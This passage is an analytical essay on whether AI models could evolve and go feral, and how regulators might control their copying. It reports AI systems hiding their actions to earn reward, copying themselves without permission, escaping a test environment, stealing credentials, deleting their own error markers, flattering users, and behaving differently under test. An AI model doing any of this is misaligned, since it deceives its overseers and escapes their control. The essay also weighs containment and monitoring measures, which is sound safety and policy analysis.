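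The coding agent example also partly answers Boudry and Friederich's earlier objection that the argument from deception is circular, because an AI would hide selfish motives only if it was already selfish. The agent needs no selfish motive to hide what it did, just a reward that is easier to earn by hiding it.

Retraining selects against deception only when people notice it. In the corner-cutting example, offenders disappear if people catch 20% of them each round. If offenders get better at passing inspection and people catch only 5%, they make up 70% of the population. Boudry and Friederich would say that such a failure isn't really Darwinian, because it doesn't require generations of steadily more selfish AI. They may be right about the label, but they accept that it would be little comfort.

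### How near is a feral AI?

In *PNAS*, Boudry mainly objected that Müller and colleagues overstate how close we are to dangerous evolution. They reply that, in experiments, AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. They claim only that the copying makes the ecosystem scenario possible, not that it resulted from evolution.

A feral population of AI models also needs copies that survive, differ from one another and pass on their differences for many generations. An exact copy of a model's weights adds no variation. However, Rana and Singh point out that an agent can also pass on its prompts, memories and tools, which are far easier to change than weights, so variation could come from these.

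A reader of Boudry's essay cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That shows agents can get past barriers meant to contain them. But an escaped agent that leaves no descendants has not started a feral population, any more than a single escaped dog has.

The two sides also disagree about how much evolution in the wild would have to come first. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, which was about known dangers that regulation could have reduced.

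Transmissible cancers, which Rainey (2026) discusses in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, are a partial counterexample to Boudry's point about history. They have arisen in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. A body controls its cells' reproduction at least as strictly as a breeder controls a dog's, yet these cells escaped that control, spread to other animals and became independent lineages that evolve by natural selection. So a lineage can go from strict control to the wild without first evolving there for a long time. But such cancers are rare, and every cell inherits machinery for dividing that evolved over billions of years. A language model inherits nothing comparable, though it may contain a great deal of information about computers.

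Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or someone's malice. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up for decades with computer viruses, the closest precedent, even though some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. He expects security experts to hunt feral AI with the help of domesticated AI, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans drove many large animals to extinction, but those animals had no allies as clever as humans.

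Decades of successful defense against worms show only that people can contain self-copying programs that depend on human authors to improve them. The known changes to the npm worm, for instance, came from people who rewrote it. A feral AI might not depend on people in this way. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive, then find code for them and add it. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages, but they can't look for the gene they need.

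A capable AI model needs far more memory and computing power than a worm, so a feral one could run on fewer machines and would be easier to notice. Boudry also makes an exception for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible. Much of his optimism depends on that judgment, which the history of viruses can't settle.

### Would it be a major transition?

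Müller and colleagues warn that evolvable AI could cause a new "major transition" in evolution. Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith popularized the term in the 1990s for events such as the joining of genes into chromosomes and of single cells into multicellular organisms. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" in such a transition.

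In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey applies a stricter test to part of this idea. He separates transitions that change how life stores and transmits information from those that also create a new kind of individual. Parts that depend on each other form a new individual only if the whole varies, reproduces and has offspring that resemble it, so that selection can act on wholes.

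Outside conditions can impose these properties on parts that lack them. Rainey reports an experiment with red and green bacteria, mixed in equal amounts in 60 small wells so that each mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded 30 of the mixtures and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose which to keep at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. The mixtures survived when the experimenters kept the yellowest ones instead. The experimenters' rules made each pair of bacterial types a unit of selection, even though the bacteria had no way of reproducing as a pair.

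Rainey thinks a society could do the same with people and AI by requiring parents to copy the contents of their personal AI to their children's devices. Families whose AI served them well might then leave more descendants, and people and AI would evolve together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, also argue that growing dependence could lead to such a combined individual. The candidates compare as follows:

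| Candidate | Does the whole reproduce? | Do offspring resemble parents? | New kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's large models and their users | No | Does not apply | No |
| Feral AI that replaces people | The AI does, alone | Yes, if copies keep their differences | No, a new competitor |
| A person with an inherited AI | Yes, if society enforces it | Only if the AI stays distinctive | Possibly |
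| A business run by an AI that others can copy | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

By this test, the outcome Szathmáry fears most, AI replacing people, would not be a transition in individuality. It would resemble the replacement of red squirrels by grey ones in parts of Britain. Rainey regards that as an ecological change, though it was still a disaster for the red squirrels. The replacement of people by AI could still count as a major transition in the wider sense, because evolution would have a new way to store and transmit information.

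Rainey's scenario for families also has a weakness, because companies constantly update AI and give everyone the same new version. If updates each year erased 10% of what was still distinctive about a family's AI, only about 7% would remain after a human generation of about 25 years. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict updates as well as require inheritance, and people would have good reason to resent it.

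Businesses avoid this problem because they can reproduce faster than people. Their offspring don't normally resemble them, but Rainey (2026) suggests that they could if a company stored its routines, training and decision rules in an AI that others could copy. Each copy could recruit new staff and run a similar company. Competition would then favor the combinations of AI and business that produced the most faithful descendants, and those businesses would probably keep the employees who complied with the AI.

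Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that people would be in charge of such a combination. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that joined another microbe to form a new kind of cell. They have since lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls them.

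## What the analogy gets right and wrong about control

The computer scientist Edward Lee claims that technology evolves beyond our control. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he argues that people can't lose control of it because "we never had control."

For most of his 40 years as an engineer, Lee believed that the programs he wrote were purely his own creations. He now calls this "digital creationism", the idea that every aspect of a technology results from a deliberate human decision. He argues that programmers supply the mutations, but that their languages, libraries and other tools shape a program more than their decisions do. A program's success, in his view, depends at least as much on the culture around it as on its design. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea designs Brittany's fishing boats, because builders copy existing boats and nobody copies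 one that sank on an early voyage.

In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett treated digital technology as a product of top-down intelligent design, unlike organisms, which evolved without a designer. He gave the internet as an obvious example.

Dennett and Lee are mostly describing different terms of the Price equation. Dennett's description fits the second term, because developers can read a program, decide what it should do and edit it. Lee's fits the first, because no developer decides how many people will copy the result. Alain's example includes both, since the sea removes bad boats and a builder decides what to change in the next one. Lee also makes a stronger claim, but nobody has measured whether tools affect a program more than its programmers' decisions do. That would be hard to measure, since people also decided what the tools should do.

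Lee makes a stronger argument when he says that good individual decisions don't guarantee good outcomes. He doubts that teaching ethics to engineers would be enough, even if every engineer then behaved well. Two trading programs can each pass a safety test and still cause a crash together, and thousands of developers can each sensibly choose the same library and end up sharing its flaws. The argument depends only on programs affecting one another or sharing code, so it holds whether or not software evolves.

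He concludes that regulators can at best nudge technology with incentives and penalties, and adds that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. The comparison doesn't quite support him, since a supertanker turns slowly but goes where its captain steers it. Some software has an operator with that kind of control, such as the company that runs a chatbot, but no one has it over the packages on npm as a whole.

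As evidence against stronger regulation, Lee says that privacy laws have mostly produced pop-ups that people click through. But a law that lets a company collect data once a user clicks "accept" barely changes the reward for collecting it. A law against collecting the data would apply no matter what users click.

### Does "it evolved" excuse anyone?

If users help to select software, they may share the blame for it. Lee says that Facebook's users, along with Mark Zuckerberg, bear some of the blame for distorted elections and even for the design of the software. If users had been happy to pay for social networking, a different design might have emerged.

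Users do have this effect as a group, but each of them casts one small vote without seeing the total, while the company sees the total, decides what counts as success and can change its mind. When GPT-4o became a flatterer, the thumbs-up ratings had come from users, but OpenAI had chosen to use them as a reward and released the model despite some testers' doubts. "It evolved" is a fair explanation of how the model came to flatter people when nobody wanted it to, but it doesn't excuse the choice of reward. Similarly, breeders who selected dogs for flat faces didn't want them to struggle to breathe, but they chose what to breed for and could see the result.

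Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC. Boudry thinks the idea that the plants might have been in control gets things backwards. He compares it to saying that poodle genes manipulate people's liking for fluffy dogs, when people bred the dogs they liked. On his view, a company can't excuse itself by saying that its own product manipulated it.

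Some outcomes are nobody's decision. Nobody chose to make 42 the usual random seed, and the maintainer of a small date package doesn't choose to have thousands of projects depend on it. Holding that maintainer responsible for every downstream failure would be unfair, because the companies that install the package have more control over where it runs. Responsibility should depend on who set the reward and who could have reversed the result. For a commercial AI model, the same company usually fills both roles.

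### Deciding what may be copied

Breeders shape animals mainly by deciding which ones reproduce. This works only if they control nearly all reproduction, and they sometimes lose that control. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on domesticated species that have gone wild, points out that many domesticated animals and plants have survived without people, even though domestication can make them less able to.

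A commenter on Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs are not wolves. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors to be friendly. A feral AI would also start with the traits people trained into it. It might lose them sooner, though, since fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make a GPT-4.1 model broadly hostile.

Whether people can control the copying of an AI model depends mostly on where its weights are. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send questions and receive answers without ever holding a copy. The company decides how many copies run and can stop them all, which is how OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

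A developer can delete an open-weight model from Hugging Face, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, alter them and pass them on. Even if the developer hosts the model without releasing its weights, thieves may steal them, and competitors can copy some of the model's traits by training on its answers.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control is conceivable for hosted models but already impossible for models whose weights have been published. Applying it to all future models would require developers to stop publishing weights. Everyone would then depend on a few companies' models, which increases the risk that they all fail together.

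A narrower rule would ban the release of AI agents that can copy themselves. Boudry endorses this proposal, although he disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how near the danger is.

*Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of letting physical robots evolve, argues that such robots could do serious harm with only the intelligence of animals, especially if many cooperated. But robots need parts and a place to assemble them, and people could guard that place. This would be harder with software, which needs only computing power that an agent might rent or hijack from anywhere.

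### Changing what is rewarded

People who can't control copying may still be able to change which variants do well. Müller and colleagues propose reshaping selection so that it works against deception and loss of control. Dog breeders did something similar when they stopped breeding from aggressive animals.

Selecting for a trait works if the trait is heritable, if the selector can recognize it, and if nobody else is selecting more strongly for the opposite. Software usually meets the first condition. Deception is a problem for the second, because a successful deceiver looks honest. Lee raises the related problem that an AI may influence the "human in the loop", as when users in that role rated GPT-4o's flattery highly.

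The third condition often fails in competitive markets, but penalties can help. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now fine providers of AI models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million. Suppose a large company could add 1% of turnover to its profits by letting its agents break a rule. If it cares only about money and the fine is the only consequence, a 3% fine deters it only if the chance of being caught is more than one in three. If the chance is one in 20, the fine would have to exceed 20% of turnover.

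Penalties also give companies a reason to hide what they do, so larger fines don't replace inspectors who can find offenders. Even a well-enforced reward can push software toward the wrong target if the regulator measures the wrong thing.

### Removing copies, and what survives

Biology's most worrying lesson is that trying to remove a population can make it harder to remove. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that let organisms escape it, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and pests to pesticides.

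Suppose 10,000 copies of a rogue program are running, and ten of them withstand a security measure that removes 99% of the others each time people apply it:

| | Vulnerable copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| After one round | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| After three rounds | About 0 | 10 | 99.9% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of resistant to vulnerable copies by 100, but the table shows that only about 11 copies are left after two rounds. The measure has worked very well so far, and defenders may be able to find and remove the rest one by one.

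The danger comes from regrowth. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 after every round, the first round removes 99% of all copies, the second 90% and the third only 9%. The same measure can therefore end an outbreak or breed a resistant one, depending on how quickly defenders follow up.

The argument also depends on resistance being heritable. If the ten copies survived because their computers happened to be switched off, their descendants will be as vulnerable as the copies that were removed, and the next round will remove 99% of them too. If all copies are identical, as in a single wave of a typical worm, there may be no resistant variant.

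The comparison with bacteria is misleading about how resistance arises. A large population of bacteria is likely to contain a few resistant mutants already, so the risk of resistance rises with the number of cells. Computer worms change mostly when their authors rewrite them, which can happen even after every copy is gone, so the risk depends less on the number of copies than on whether anyone is still working on the program. An AI that could rewrite itself might combine both problems, since every surviving copy could write new versions.

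The argument also fails if defenders remove every copy, because there are no survivors to select among. Removing every copy becomes much harder as the number of copies grows. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, they have a 99% chance of finding all ten copies, since 0.999¹⁰ is 0.99. With 10,000 copies, their chance of finding them all is about 1 in 22,000. To raise it to 99%, they would need to reduce their chance of missing each copy to about one in a million.

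Boudry notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. That is true of human diseases, but rinderpest, a disease of cattle, has also been eradicated. Smallpox had no animal host in which to persist, and it left visible marks on the people it infected. Software can persist unusually well, because a file on a backup disk doesn't age. The npm worm that returned after 111 days was identical to the earlier copy.

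The resistance argument also fails if one operator can change every copy. When a company patches a hosted model, it replaces resistant copies along with vulnerable ones. But retraining can bring selection back. If the company retrains the model until its monitoring software raises no more alarms, the training may remove only the behavior that the software detects. Keeping some tests out of training would help, for much the same reason that doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve.

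The medical practice of combining drugs also carries over fairly well. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one will probably not resist the others. Suppose that one in 1,000 copies of a program withstands a given security measure, and one in 1,000 withstands a second. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one copy in a million withstands both, and a population of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a copy. The calculation fails if the measures share a weakness.

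A common farming practice would not help control computer worms. Farmers who grow crops that kill insects often plant an ordinary crop nearby, so that vulnerable insects survive and mate with resistant ones. This slows the spread of resistance. Computer worms don't mate, so leaving part of a network unprotected would only give them machines to infect.

### Tools that biology lacks

No doctor can send a message that repairs every bacterium in a patient. Software offers several tools of this kind, but how well they work depends on who holds the copies:

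| Tool | Model hosted by one company | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the files | The company can inspect the weights | Anyone can inspect the weights |
| Patching | The company can replace every copy | Each user must install the patch |
| Revoking access | The company can cut off a user or shut the model down | Existing copies keep working |
| Logs | The company can record every request | Each user decides whether to keep any |

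Downloaded models have the advantage in the first row, since outsiders can study them without permission. But reading a model's weights is much less informative than reading an ordinary program, because there is no obvious way to tell from the numbers what the model will do. Readers can miss harmful code even in an ordinary program, as a scanner missed the npm worm.

Patches can do harm as well as good. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed so many computers because the company could update millions of them within minutes.

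Revoking access may not stop an agent that has found another way in. One reader of Boudry's essay describes the Hugging Face break-in as the work of agents that stole credentials, moved their control system between public services and ran many short-lived sandboxes. If so, closing one account would have done little to stop them.

Logs are useful only if the agents can't alter them. One agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its own error markers, and an agent that can do that could presumably edit its own logs too.

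### Keeping track of descendants

Horse breeders keep studbooks, and epidemiologists sequence viruses to work out who infected whom. Both methods depend on evidence of descent, either a record someone makes at the time or a mark left by heredity. Software could have excellent records of descent, like those kept in Git, but only about a fifth of the models on Hugging Face had a card that listed their actual parent.

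Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact AI agents to keep records of descent. These would cover weights, prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and the settings under which each agent runs. Their reason is that an agent can now change a great deal while it works. They cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also combine these changes with updates to the underlying model. A record of the weights alone would omit the changes to the prompt, skills and memory.

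On their own, such records help only after someone discovers a flaw, by showing which other variants probably inherited it. The company can then repair the variants it hosts, and people can use the records to see whom to warn about the downloaded ones.

The European Union already has a rule about when a modified model counts as a new one. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) explains when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge,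 2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The law firm Freshfields adds that modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are among the most advanced and so carry systemic risk.

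These thresholds are high. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a fine-tuning run of 10²¹ operations is one ten-thousandth of the original training compute and would have to be over 3,000 times as large to count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a company's own later versions never count as new models, however much computation they take. The European Commission (2025) concedes that distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends, so it treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life. Whether an alteration creates a new model can therefore depend on who makes it. This would be an odd way to classify organisms, but it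 suits a rule about responsibility, because a company can't escape its duties by renaming an updated model. If the model has systemic risk, the company has to keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

The rule has a serious weakness as a way of tracking lineages because the computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its inherited traits have changed. Merging two models takes hardly any training. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safety training or make the model hostile. And if ten developers in a chain each add 10% of the original computation, the total doubles without any of them reaching a third. The Commission assesses significant changes case by case, so it could still act, but only if someone noticed the changes.

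Developers who do cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and the new training data. If everyone who modified a model did this, the records would be enough to build a good family tree, just as a chain of edits is enough to reconstruct a program. But most people who modify models fall below the threshold, so most links will be missing. Licences don't reliably fill the gap, since developers on Hugging Face often replace them even when the terms forbid it.

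Open-source models may also be exempt from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption supports research and spares small developers paperwork, but it also means that records may be least complete for the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act since August 2, 2026. Stan reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026)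 dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission's own page gives July 18, 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the same one-third threshold.

Restricting market access works best for hosted models. A company can stop serving European customers, but a ban on supplying a model doesn't delete the copies that Europeans have already downloaded.

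### When is an agent too evolvable to release?

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. Existing rules cover areas such as intended use, cybersecurity and human oversight, but they argue that none of these would show when a single AI system turns into a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. Testing for deception isn't enough either, because a deceptive variant matters more if it can persist and combine with others.

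They propose these conditions for release:

| Condition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Agents can't obtain cloud computing by themselves | Cloud companies must be able to recognize an agent with stolen credentials |
| Agents can't deploy themselves without supervision | A supervisor who approves everything adds little |
| Each variant has a signature that people can revoke | Someone running a copy at home can skip the check |
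| Agents run in sandboxes | Agents have already broken out of some |
| Independent logs record high-risk actions | Someone has to read them |
| Agents pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions | An agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test |

The first condition seems the most useful, because a self-copying agent needs somewhere to run. This condition also puts some of the work on a few cloud companies instead of on every developer. The signatures help among companies that cooperate, much as a registry can refuse unsigned packages, but they will not stop a criminal.

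Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are prohibitions. A numerical threshold could resemble the one for worms. Suppose an escaped agent tries to copy itself ten times a day and succeeds 2% of the time. If defenders remove each copy after three days, it makes an average of 10 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.6 new copies, and the population dies out. If they take six days, it makes 1.2, and the population can grow. The agent is the same in both cases, so a laboratory test of the agent alone can't show whether it is safe to release. Regulators would also need to know how quickly defenders can find and remove it.

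### The precautionary principle

The case for acting now depends partly on what to do when experts disagree. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. The principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

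They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks share similar intuitions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had read Hendrycks and cite him in their argument, so the two forecasts aren't independent.

Boudry replies that precaution has a poor record because it counts the risks of a new technology and ignores the risks of going without it. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Another of his examples is that Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

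His objection applies better to planning for the worst than to the Rio wording, which already limits precaution to cost-effective measures. A measure that costs $C$ and lowers the probability of a loss $L$ by $\Delta p$ is worth taking if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

If a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of the measure, the measure is worthwhile if it lowers the disaster's probability by more than 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000). This supports Müller and colleagues, since a very large $L$ can justify action against an unlikely threat. But their rule fixes $L$ and leaves out $\Delta p$, so under it a measure that hardly reduces the risk would be as justified as one that nearly eliminates it. One country's ban on publishing weights, for example, might achieve little if developers elsewhere kept publishing them.

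Boudry doesn't reject precaution altogether. He mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who accepts a narrower version for catastrophic and irreversible risks. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The ban would do little harm because few people have a legitimate reason to release one.

The two sides also disagree about how well regulators can foresee a threat. Müller and colleagues say that before COVID-19, people knew all the conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts this because many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He thinks it will be equally hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble. If he is right, regulators have a reason to prefer measures that work without a prediction, such as limits on how fast any program can spread.

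The case for precaution is strongest for published weights, because a company that keeps a model's weights private this year can still publish them next year, but it can't retract them once they are published. Waiting therefore has some value even if the danger is uncertain, because the company can use the time to learn more. In the meantime, though, outside researchers can't study the weights and customers stay dependent on the company.
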